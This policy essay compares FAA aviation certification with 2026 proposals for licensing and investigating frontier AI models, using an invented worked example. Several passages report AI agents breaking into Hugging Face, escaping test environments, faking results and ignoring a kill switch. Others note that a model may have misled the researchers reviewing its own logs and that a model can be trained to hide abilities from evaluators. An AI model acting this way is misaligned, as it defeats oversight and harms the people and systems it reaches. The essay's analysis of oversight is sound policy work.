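Suppose a large AI company trains a general-purpose model. A medical software company fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of data) to summarize patients' records and suggest diagnoses, and a hospital buys the result. The table compares a complete copy of the FAA's system with Anthropic's framework. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

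| Party | Approval under a full copy of the FAA's system | Duties under Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | A type certificate for the model and a production certificate for its security and data centers | Tests, public reports, independent evaluation and a security program |
| Medical software company | A supplemental type certificate for the fine-tuned version | None, unless it is also a very large developer |
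| Hospital | An operating certificate that lists the approved version and its uses | None |
| Doctors and nurses | A rating for this particular system | None |

The software company would have to show that its version was safe and that fine-tuning hadn't weakened the original safeguards. It would probably need test data from the AI company to do this, just as a firm that modifies airliners often needs engineering data from the manufacturer. The hospital's certificate might allow the system to summarize records for a doctor to review but forbid it from setting drug doses. The agency would first check that the hospital had trained its staff, assigned someone to track errors, and planned for outages.

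Other authorities already do some of this work. The Food and Drug Administration can regulate software that diagnoses disease as a medical device, and states license hospitals and doctors. A federal AI agency wouldn't need to repeat their reviews, but it would have to connect them. If an AI company replaces the model underlying a software company's diagnostic tool, the tool may behave differently, and the doctors using it may not know. In aviation, a major design change requires approval, and the airline knows which version it is flying.

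Suppose the summaries start leaving out patients' allergies. If the AI company runs the model on its own servers, an agency can order the company to restore the previous version, which removes the fault from every hospital. The agency would have to consider timing, because withdrawing a tool in the middle of a shift creates new risks, whereas an airliner is safe once grounded.

But if the AI company publishes the weights, the software company can download the model without signing a contract, and the hospital can run its version on its own computers. The AI company doesn't know that either has a copy and can't switch it off. The agency can still forbid anyone to use the faulty version. A hospital that hears about the order will probably obey, but a criminal with a copy will ignore it.

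Even limited sharing can lead to the same result. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. Within a week, other people had posted copies on several websites.

For a model with published weights, approval before publication is therefore the agency's only chance to stop dangerous uses. The agency would have to assess what others could turn the model into, including after removing its safeguards. The hospital's operating certificate becomes more useful for controlling law-abiding users, because the agency can tell license holders which versions they may run even when the developer can't recall the model. A licensing system that covers only developers gives up this control over users.

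Publishing weights also has benefits. The hospital can keep patients' data in the building, and nobody can change the model without the hospital's knowledge. Hugging Face reportedly used an open-weight model on its own computers to defend against OpenAI's agents, according to Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*. A rule strict enough to keep dangerous weights from criminals might also have prevented Hugging Face from using that model.

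### Why the proposals stop at the developer

One practical reason is that an agency with a few hundred specialists could monitor a handful of developers but could not inspect every business that uses their models. *Certified Safe* argues that approval is feasible partly because dangerous capabilities are so expensive to reach that there will be few models to regulate.

The harms that licensing is meant to prevent are also a reason to license the developer rather than the user. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon won't apply for a user's license, so the protection has to be in the model or in the developer's controls over it. For ordinary uses, supporters of a narrow license can repeat Montgomery's 2023 argument that existing regulators are already responsible for lending, medicine and other fields. AI companies also have a commercial reason to prefer this division, because requiring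 licenses for deployers would make it harder to sell to them.

Private flying has a much worse safety record than the airlines, which suggests that leaving out operators would make an AI licensing system less effective at preventing harm. The airlines' record is therefore a weak argument for copying design approval alone.

An agency that doesn't license deployers also loses a source of information. Airlines have to report many failures, and manufacturers learn from these reports how their aircraft behave after years of use. If only developers were licensed, a hospital would have no duty to tell the agency about the missing allergies. The AI company would find out only if the software company passed the complaint on.

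In July 2026, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of its models, which it chose to run with weaker safeguards in its own systems. Many of the questions the FAA asks an airline about management, procedures and supervision would have been as relevant as questions about the models' design. The case for an operating certificate may therefore be strongest for organizations that let agents act with little supervision, including developers, rather than for everyone who uses a chatbot.

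### Who investigates an AI accident?

The NTSB investigates aviation accidents and serious accidents in other kinds of transportation (Fortune, 2025). Federal law lets its investigators enter an accident site, examine records and test wreckage. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses, and a court can enforce the subpoena. It often relies on a manufacturer's engineers, who know the aircraft best, but it leads the inquiry and publishes its own conclusions. Nobody may use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so the inquiry can concentrate on causes.

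The NTSB's separation from the FAA mattered in the Washington case. *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reports the board's conclusion that the FAA had let helicopters fly close to the airport with nothing to keep them apart from airplanes, and had failed to act on recommendations to move them. An investigator inside the FAA would have had to blame its own employer. An AI agency would face the same conflict if it investigated a disaster caused by a model it had approved.

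The NTSB is independent, but it can't make anyone follow its recommendations. Since 2008 it has recommended equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are, but the equipment is still not standard, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’* (2026). The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, publicly opposed a House bill that she thought too weak. She also told senators that she would support making the recommendations the board issued after the DC collision legally binding, according to Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026). In late July 2026, eighteen months after the collision, the House and Senate were still negotiating.

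OpenAI was the main investigator of the Hugging Face break-in. It worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and told Fortune (2026) that its own Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. OpenAI published its findings on August 26. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, published a separate report on how the agents had behaved and reasoned.

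Three researchers wrote that second report after six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The researchers did not examine how the behavior arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. They could ask for data but not collect it themselves, and they couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from their report except a general description of these terms. The NTSB, by contrast, sets the scope of its own inquiries and gathers its own evidence.

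The researchers nevertheless learned a great deal. The original plan was a two-day visit, but OpenAI later invited them back twice. It first gave them records of about 285 agents' work, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later gave them records of 1,196 agents' work. Wijk and colleagues said that the later visits had greatly expanded and changed their report. They also said that OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted.

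Even so, their independence was limited. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyze the records. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the break-in, did most of this reading, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. They also wrote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their judgments while they drafted the report and negotiated cuts. They stood by their conclusions, but an investigator with subpoena power would not have to worry about losing access.

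METR had asked for more in a post published before its researchers arrived. It wanted outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search training data for earlier signs of the behavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months. These powers would suit an AI version of the NTSB, because running a model again is the closest equivalent to testing the wreckage of a plane.

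Public officials had weaker or less suitable tools. MeriTalk reported that on July 30 a coalition of policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation. The next day, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Altman to request a briefing. On August 20, Alabama issued OpenAI a subpoena, which had legal force. But it relied on a law against deceptive business practices, as the title of the Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) shows. Investigators in such a case look for violations of consumer law, which gives the company a strong reason to let its lawyers decide what its engineers may say.

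Two bills would create something closer to the NTSB. In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that would have subpoena power, publish its findings and have no regulatory role (ExecutiveGov, *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*). The president would appoint its five members, subject to Senate confirmation (SC Media, *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*). On November 18, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. Its board could not enforce rules or assign legal liability, but it would sit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (Infosecurity Magazine, *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*).

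Markey's design offers more independence. The cybersecurity agency is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which would decide on shutdowns under the Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed both House bills, that department would house the board that might have to criticize its shutdown orders.

Both proposed boards are mainly for cyber incidents. Markey's would concentrate on federal systems and critical infrastructure, so an attack on Hugging Face might not qualify. The hospital's missing allergy information almost certainly wouldn't, although it might injure more people. The NTSB doesn't have this problem, because its authority covers aviation accidents whatever their cause.

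### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Besides investigating serious failures, the aviation industry learns from mistakes that hurt nobody, largely through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report an error or a near miss, and NASA removes their names before sharing the report. NASA is easier to trust because it can't suspend anyone's certificate. The FAA may not use the report to punish them, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA hears about it from someone else.

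AI developers have many near misses to report. In May 2026, METR described 44 incidents in which agents at leading companies had acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping test environments or faking results. Outsiders learn of such events mostly when a company chooses to disclose them. Public databases can't fill this gap; the summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, is labeled "AI generated".

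Alabama's subpoena shows how an investigation can discourage reporting. One of its sixteen requests was for the name of every OpenAI employee who had raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The state may want these people as witnesses, but an engineer who expects her name to reach a prosecutor's office will be more reluctant to put a concern in writing. By contrast, a coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI to protect employees from retaliation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

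Companies have similar incentives. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, quotes a warning that companies might hide weaknesses if reporting them automatically led to punishment. The FAA waives penalties for honest mistakes but still acts on accidents and crimes. An AI reporting system would need a similar boundary so that companies couldn't escape responsibility by confessing.

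Markey's bill includes a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting cybersecurity near misses. Anthropic would have developers provide anonymous internal channels for concerns and would ban retaliation against people who go to the government. It would also exempt reports of serious incidents from public-records laws. Several other 2026 bills would make developers report incidents by a deadline. Mandatory reports are useful, but they usually cover only events above some level of severity, and company lawyers will read them before the government does.

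An AI version of aviation's reporting system would also have to protect its users mainly from their employers, at least until engineers themselves are licensed. A pilot reports a mistake partly because the FAA could otherwise suspend her certificate. AI engineers have no certificates to lose, so a regulator's promise of leniency would give them little reason to report. They are more likely to fear losing their jobs or breaching a confidentiality agreement.

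### The rest of a model's life, and other countries

An aircraft may fly for thirty years, and its manufacturer's duties last as long. AI developers often retire a model after a year or two, though customers may not be ready to stop using it. Anthropic's framework would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering all the models they offer to customers. Under that wording, a developer could publish a model's weights, stop offering the model and no longer have to report on it, while other people kept using their copies. *Certified Safe* would attach post-deployment duties to the approval, which is closer to aviation. Either approach would also need a rule for developers that go bankrupt, because the agency would then have nobody it could order to fix the model.

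International recognition is even less developed. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept one another's airworthiness certificates and pilot licenses if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. An agreement between the United States and the European Union also lets each rely on much of the other's work when approving a foreign design. A manufacturer can therefore sell an airliner around the world without repeating every test in every country.

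A developer can offer a model in a hundred countries on the day it is released, but countries have no agreement to recognize each other's AI approvals. Anthropic wrote its framework mainly for the US government and encourages other governments to adapt it. If they adapt it separately, a developer may face many different tests for the same model, and small countries may have to accept a foreign approval they had no part in.

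Accidents can also cross borders. SC Media reports that OpenAI has confirmed its agents gained access to a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency. If a US-built airliner crashed in Australia, international rules would put Australian investigators in charge and entitle the United States, as the country of design, to take part. No equivalent rule for AI gives Australia access to OpenAI's records in California.

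## How would a model pass through such an agency, step by step?

*Certified Safe*, which Cole Salvador wrote as a Harvard undergraduate, describes the certification process in the most detail. It proposes a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy, though the Department of Commerce could also house it. The agency would use a version of the FAA's type certification to certify the model itself, while other rules would cover the products that other companies build on it. The process has five phases.

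| Phase | What the developer submits | What the agency decides | What happens if the agency isn't satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | A report of how much computation it plans to use | Whether the project needs certification | It can bring in a project slightly below the threshold, or one with an unusual design |
| Before training | An application for a Training Authorization | Whether training may begin | The developer may not train the model |
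| Training | Test results from the unfinished model, and a plan for the final tests | Whether training may continue, and what the finished model must satisfy | Tighter security or a pause |
| Compliance showing and finding | The finished model, test results and supporting arguments | Whether the developer may deploy the model, and how | More tests, a changed model or a narrower deployment |
| Post-deployment | Incident reports and repeated tests | Whether the certificate stands | Fines, suspension or revocation |

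Salvador sets no deadline for these decisions and doesn't mention appeals. An AI developer would surely want a right to appeal, like the one FAA certificate holders have to the NTSB.

### Permission to train

Suppose a company called Northlake wants to train a model called Heron with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The example and all its numbers are invented.

Heron needs certification because Northlake plans to train it with three times the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The count includes pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of general data, and the fine-tuning that follows. The agency can roughly check Northlake's figure against the company's hardware. If Northlake has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40 percent of that speed in practice, it can perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, training Heron would take 7.5 million seconds, or about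 87 days. If inspectors find the same chips still training Heron after six months, they have good reason to doubt the figure Northlake reported.

Northlake next applies for a Training Authorization, the agency's permission to start training. The application describes Heron's design, training data and planned deployment. It includes a training schedule and predictions of what Heron will be able to do at various stages. It also describes the safety measures during training and the security of every data center that will hold the weights. A Board of agency officials and independent machine-learning experts reviews the application and can ask for more information.

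The predictions, which Salvador calls checkpoint capability estimates, are his own addition to the FAA's procedure. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, which it can test. Before training starts, Northlake has to predict Heron's test results at several checkpoints and give a range for each. It can base the predictions partly on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier models that relate a model's overall error to the computation and data used in training. The formulas are less reliable for predicting particular abilities, so a dangerous skill may still appear without warning.

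Northlake predicts that halfway through training, Heron will answer 40 to 50 percent of the questions correctly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The Board uses such predictions to decide how strong the security must be, and adds a margin in case Heron is more capable than predicted. A developer has a reason to predict accurately, because it will pay for security it doesn't need if its prediction is too high, and the Board may interrupt its training if the prediction is too low.

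If the Board can't confirm that the predictions are reasonable and the protections are in place, Northlake isn't allowed to train Heron. It could presumably apply again with better evidence or a more secure data center, or plan a smaller model.

### Supervision during training

At the halfway checkpoint, Heron answers 58 percent of the questions, well above the predicted range. Northlake must revise its later predictions, but it doesn't have to explain the result, since that may be impossible. The Board orders tighter security. It could also pause training if it would not have authorized Heron given the new predictions. Salvador gives the extreme example of a model that matches the best existing ones after a third of its training and is likely to improve much further.

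Meanwhile, Northlake and the agency work out how to judge the finished model. Salvador schedules this work during training, which usually takes several months, so that it adds little delay. The agency takes the lead on the certification basis, the list of requirements Heron must meet. Northlake takes the lead on the certification plan, which describes the tests and arguments that will show Heron meets them.

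Salvador wants each requirement to be specific and testable, and the full list to be enough to establish that the model is ready to deploy. Aviation rules, for example, require a twin-engine airliner that has reached 400 feet after takeoff to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent. He doesn't write such a code for AI. He suggests that early versions rely more on broad principles, because a list of precise requirements can look complete and still miss a danger. The agency could add special conditions if an unusual ability appeared during training, much as the FAA wrote 32 for the Airbus A380.

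Heron's certification basis includes a requirement on biological weapons. Northlake and the agency choose a set of harmless laboratory-planning tasks that stand in for steps in making a weapon. Access to Heron must not raise non-experts' success rate on these tasks by more than five percentage points compared with using only the internet. The certification plan includes a trial with 600 volunteers, half of whom will use Heron.

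### From the trial to the deployment card

In the trial, 8 percent of the internet group and 10 percent of the Heron group succeed. A difference of two points is within the limit, but chance may have made it smaller than the true effect. With n people in each group, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92/n + 0.10 × 0.90/n).

With 300 people in each group, the margin is about 4.6 points, so the true increase could be as high as 6.6 points. The Board therefore asks for a new trial with 1,000 people in each group. The success rates are the same, but the margin falls to 2.5 points. The increase is therefore unlikely to exceed 4.5 points, so Heron meets the requirement.

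The agency checks Northlake's results with full access to the model. It repeats a sample of the experiments, without telling Northlake in advance which ones, and runs its own private tests. It also looks at the evidence as a whole, since some requirements will be too abstract for a single test. For those, Northlake has to break its claim into smaller claims and support each with evidence, as engineers do in other industries where failures can kill people.

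The tests must also reflect how customers will be able to use the model. Northlake had planned to let them fine-tune Heron. When testers fine-tune it, Heron refuses fewer dangerous requests, and 22 percent of the volunteers using it succeed. That is 14 percentage points above the internet group, so Heron fails the requirement for this kind of deployment. Northlake could retrain Heron, but it would then have to repeat a large sample of the earlier tests. It decides not to offer fine-tuning.

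The agency then issues a model deployment card, which lets Northlake offer Heron from its own servers with the model's safeguards on. Northlake may not let customers fine-tune the model. It also may not publish the weights, because anyone who had them could fine-tune it. Any deployment the card doesn't permit is illegal. Heron would have received no card if it had failed in every version and every kind of deployment that Northlake was willing to accept.

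Along with the card, Northlake receives instructions for continued safety. It must report harm and near misses, admit inspectors, and work with the agency to retest Heron periodically. Retesting is necessary because other people's inventions can make an old model more dangerous. Suppose that a year later someone writes software that makes Heron much better at planning experiments, and a new trial shows an increase of nine points. The agency could then suspend the certificate until Northlake blocks that use.

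Northlake must also tell the agency when it plans to fine-tune Heron against a newly discovered threat. Heron can normally stay in use while the agency repeats some of the tests. This avoids delaying an urgent repair, but customers meanwhile use a version that the agency has not fully checked.

### Five problems that Salvador left open

*Certified Safe* grades twelve practical difficulties and calls five of them deep, meaning that certification can't succeed without much more work on them.

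A developer could get a card for one model and quietly offer customers another, unapproved one. It could also train a model to hide an ability unless the user enters a password, so that the agency tests a weaker model than the developer can use. Salvador suggests technical checks that would link the finished model to the training run that the agency supervised. He also wants protections and rewards for whistleblowers. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests, and in 2015 an employee defied his supervisors' instructions and explained this to regulators.

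An agency might not be able to anticipate every serious danger when it sets the certification basis, partly because people tend to assume that future disasters will resemble past ones. Several minor faults can also combine into a major one, even if the model passes a separate test for each. For many requirements, developers may have no reliable test.

The efficiency gains that Altman had mentioned to the Senate also make the compute threshold a problem. Salvador cites a forecast that a capability level costing over $150 million to reach in 2024 would cost about $1 million by 2028. The agency would have to lower the threshold to catch dangerous models but raise it to keep its workload manageable. He proposes letting the agency move the threshold in either direction, perhaps with lighter duties for smaller models.

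The last serious problem is delay, which could let China catch up with the United States. Salvador expects reviews to get faster with experience. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even as it approved more drugs. But 11 months is still a long time for a model that its developer may replace within a year.

To address these problems, he recommends most urgently improving tests, starting to write the conditions for deployment, and tracking the chips and data centers capable of training frontier models. Before certification begins, he also wants legal protection for whistleblowers and research on how to reduce delay and better choose which models need certification. The agency would have to guard developers' secrets, perhaps by making officials wait before they take a job at a company they have regulated. He also recommends that any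 system of AI regulation cover development as well as deployment, and consider at least one approval gate and some use of checkpoint predictions.

I would put the missing requirements and tests first among the five. Without them, the agency could collect a lot of information about Heron and still have no good basis for issuing or refusing the card.

### How the design has aged

Salvador chose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which no known model had passed in 2024. Developers rarely publish their training computation, but he estimated that the largest model of the time used around 10^25 FLOP and cited research showing growth of four to five times a year. At that rate, computation grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so the largest models would have crossed the threshold around the end of 2025. This extrapolation suggests that a threshold meant for future models now covers some existing ones.

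He also assumed that developers released a new generation of models every one to two years, citing GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. He expected the agency to receive only a few new projects a year, which is one reason he thought it could manage with a small expert staff. By 2026, developers were also releasing improved versions between generations, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often only months apart.

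The agency would have to decide which of these versions needed a new certificate. The threshold counts all the training behind a model, so giving Heron even a little more training would produce another model above 10^26 FLOP. Salvador would allow small changes to existing models without a full Board, but unlike the FAA's rules for aircraft, his design doesn't define a small change. Too strict a definition might force Northlake to recruit 2,000 volunteers for every new version, while too loose a definition could let a series of small changes turn Heron into a model that nobody had properly tested.

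Salvador thought secret training would be fairly easy to detect, partly because a 2023 executive order required large data centers to report their location and capacity to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so Congress or the agency would have to create a new reporting requirement. A training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars is still hard to hide.

### Models that never leave the developer

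Requiring approval only at release can't stop a developer from using a model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. Such a system is already doing useful work, even if the company never sells it. Companies often give internal systems fewer safeguards and more power than public ones. For research, some use "helpful-only" models, designed to comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs.

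Outsiders know little about how companies use their models internally. Customers, journalists and competitors find faults in public models, but they don't see models used only inside a company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, acknowledged that this lack of information is significant and called it a governance problem in its own right.

Rules written for products on sale may not cover models that a developer uses only in-house. According to Kwon and Casper, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 could be enforced only against systems released outside the company. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, cover internal use and require quarterly summaries, but they leave important terms such as "extensively" undefined. The European Union's AI Act appears to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, unless the company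 developed and uses it only for scientific research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is exempt. None of these laws and bills requires a developer to get a license before training a model.

*Certified Safe* would require a developer to get a Training Authorization for any model above the threshold, whatever it intends to do with the model. The paper also counts use inside the company as deployment, so internal use would need approval too, although the requirements may differ. For example, the agency might ask less about bias if only trusted employees will use the model.

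Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs information to begin oversight but can get it only through oversight. The training gate helps with this. If Northlake must apply before it trains Heron, the agency knows that Heron exists, roughly how capable it will be and where the weights are. But the gate doesn't stop Northlake's engineers from copying the finished model and secretly using it during the official tests. Salvador relies heavily on whistleblowers to expose such use.

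Internal models are also hard to certify because they keep changing. A company has to give its customers a reasonably stable product, but it can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time, so a model's card may be out of date within days. Kwon and Casper point out that the NRC keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, where they have access to live monitoring data. Resident inspectors at the largest AI developers would suit a changing model better than a single approval, though they would need enough expertise to recognize important changes.

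The Hugging Face break-in shows another limit of the training gate. It began during a test with weakened safeguards, and Salvador's process would require similar tests because the agency needs to know the worst a model can do. An authorization would therefore have prevented the break-in only if the agency had required better isolation and checked it. The agency should also require a reliable way to shut the agents down. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes an OpenAI agent that failed to respond to a kill switch and bypassed several fail-safes before someone stopped it manually.

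By late 2026, internal use had become part of the policy debate. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, a draft bill from Anthropic would explicitly allow a model's internal use to be suspended, but only by a federal court acting at the Commerce Department's request. Both proposals would give the government less control than a Training Authorization, which a developer would need before the model existed.

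Salvador suggested that an agency might begin by requiring approval before release, and add approval before training once models became more attractive to thieves. The break-in is a good reason to reverse that order, since it mostly involved an unreleased model. Approval before training may also be easier to introduce. Judging a developer's security, isolation and predictions would be difficult, but the agency would not yet have to decide whether a finished model was safe for the public.

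## What would the 2026 proposals let the government block?

Salvador's agency would have to approve a model before its developer could train or release it. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own proposals in 2026. Anthropic's would let a developer proceed unless the government found grounds to intervene, and OpenAI's would let a developer proceed even if it did. Two proposals from the left of Congress would require developers to get permission first.

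### Amodei's essay

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 10, 2026), Dario Amodei named the FAA as his model. He argued that frontier models, like airplanes, should go through technical testing and auditing, and that their release should be "blocked or reversed" if they fall short of high safety standards. In 2023, he had told the Senate that new models should have to pass safety tests before release.

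In between, Anthropic had mainly asked lawmakers for transparency, and it supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Amodei said this was because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, and he feared that an early law would impose useless paperwork and miss the real risks. He now considered the risks proven, above all by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model he said had upended cybersecurity around the world. He expected biological risks to follow soon.

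Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model if it judged the risks unacceptable in light of those tests. Amodei wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. He was open to having the tests run by either an agency similar to the FAA or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

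The essay leaves open whether the developer must show that a model is safe enough or the government must show that it is too dangerous. The FAA refuses a certificate until the manufacturer has shown that its aircraft complies. In Amodei's list, the government acts once it determines that a model is too dangerous, which suggests that a model with unclear results could go on sale. In the invented example of Heron, the first trial didn't establish whether the model met the limit, so Northlake had to run a larger one before release. If the government had to show that the risk was unacceptable, the same unclear result would have helped Northlake.

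### Anthropic's framework

The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic published the same day, turns the essay into detailed provisions. It applies only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, by developers that each year earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in *Certified Safe*, but the financial tests exempt most companies that might reach it. A well-funded start-up with no product could train a very capable model and remain exempt until it spent over $1 billion on AI research in a year. An agency would review these criteria at least annually, and Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may eventually have to replace the compute threshold.

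The framework sets several deadlines.

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and test results | On general release of a model that is materially more capable, or has materially weaker safeguards, than earlier ones |
| Publish a risk report | At least every six months |
| Report a critical safety incident to the agency | Within 15 days of discovering it |
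| Begin regular independent evaluation | Within six months of the law's enactment |

Aircraft manufacturers have 24 hours to report failures, including ones far less serious than the critical safety incidents on Anthropic's list. That list covers the theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI might have had no duty to report it unless it involved that kind of deception.

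The agency could intervene only if it identified one of four violations. Three are procedural: missing reports or evaluations, an evaluator who was unqualified or had an interest in the result, and an evaluator who had too little time or access. The fourth is a finding, in the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation, that models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

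The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it had corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use. These remedies mostly come after a release, so a developer that skipped the evaluation could still sell its new model and then face a ban on the next one. This system is more like an airworthiness directive than a type certificate, because the agency doesn't have to review and approve each new model before its release.

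Anthropic offers lawmakers several ways to limit the agency further. Congress could require the agency to sue instead of imposing remedies itself, perhaps with temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent. Congress could also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. Then, if government scientists found a biological danger that the evaluator had missed, the agency could not block the model on that ground. The FAA, by contrast, may carry out any test it considers necessary and must itself agree that a design complies.

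### The draft bill

Anthropic later chose among these options and wrote its choices into a draft bill. On October 16, Politico reported that the company was privately showing the bill to members of Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, the government could block the release or use of a model only when it could foresee an imminent, large-scale danger, defined as damage above $1 billion or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

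The draft's grounds for suspension omit automated research, one of the four risks listed in June. The government therefore could not suspend a model solely because it greatly accelerated the development of more dangerous successors.

Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report an imminent risk from a model to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Even if Commerce officials agreed, they could not shut the model down themselves. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, they would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend it, and no other agency or official could halt the model's development, deployment or internal use.

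The harm levels describe a risk, so nobody would have to die before the government could act, although some coverage made the levels sound like a count of casualties. The word "imminent" is a harder obstacle, because a model that taught thousands of people to make a pathogen might make an attack much more likely over several years without any particular attack being about to happen. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading developers had disclosed caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage.

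The FAA, by contrast, can act first, and the certificate holder can appeal afterwards. It grounded 737-9s the day after the Alaska Airlines accident, which had caused only minor injuries. With 177 people aboard, a repeat could have exceeded the draft's limit of 50, so the harm level might not have prevented the order. But under the draft, officials would have had to convince a judge that another failure was imminent before anyone had inspected the other aircraft.

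A serious argument for asking a judge is that an agency able to halt a company's main product could use the threat to punish a critic or reward a friend. Anthropic has faced this danger. CNA notes that the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The draft would protect both Anthropic and its competitors from similar treatment. But going to court takes time, and the department would have to explain a highly technical danger to a judge who has probably never tested a model.

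The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In June, Anthropic argued that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal system met or exceeded the strongest measures in its framework. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represents the framework's proposals, but it adopts one of the weaker enforcement options Anthropic listed in June, so it is debatable whether the draft meets Anthropic's condition.

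### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its proposal on June 2, eight days before Anthropic's. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reproduces and criticizes it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which takes its title from OpenAI's document. OpenAI's proposal would require developers to submit frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests advanced models, for evaluation before release. Executive Order 14409 only invites developers to share models with the government before release.

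CAISI could not block a release, and if it failed to finish its evaluation in time, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan points out that the requirement would therefore have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and equipment to keep up with every frontier release. Even if CAISI finished and the results were alarming, the company would still decide whether to release the model, much as it would under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025. Khan says liability for severe harm is the provision meant to attach consequences to the other duties, although OpenAI states it only as a principle.

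OpenAI's proposal would require government scientists, some with access to classified information about weapons, to examine a model before its public release, but would not let them block it. They might warn the developer about a danger it had missed, and a company that released the model after such a warning would have trouble claiming ignorance. Anthropic's framework would allow the government to block a release but would not require it to examine the model first. The FAA's procedure includes both a required examination and the power to refuse.

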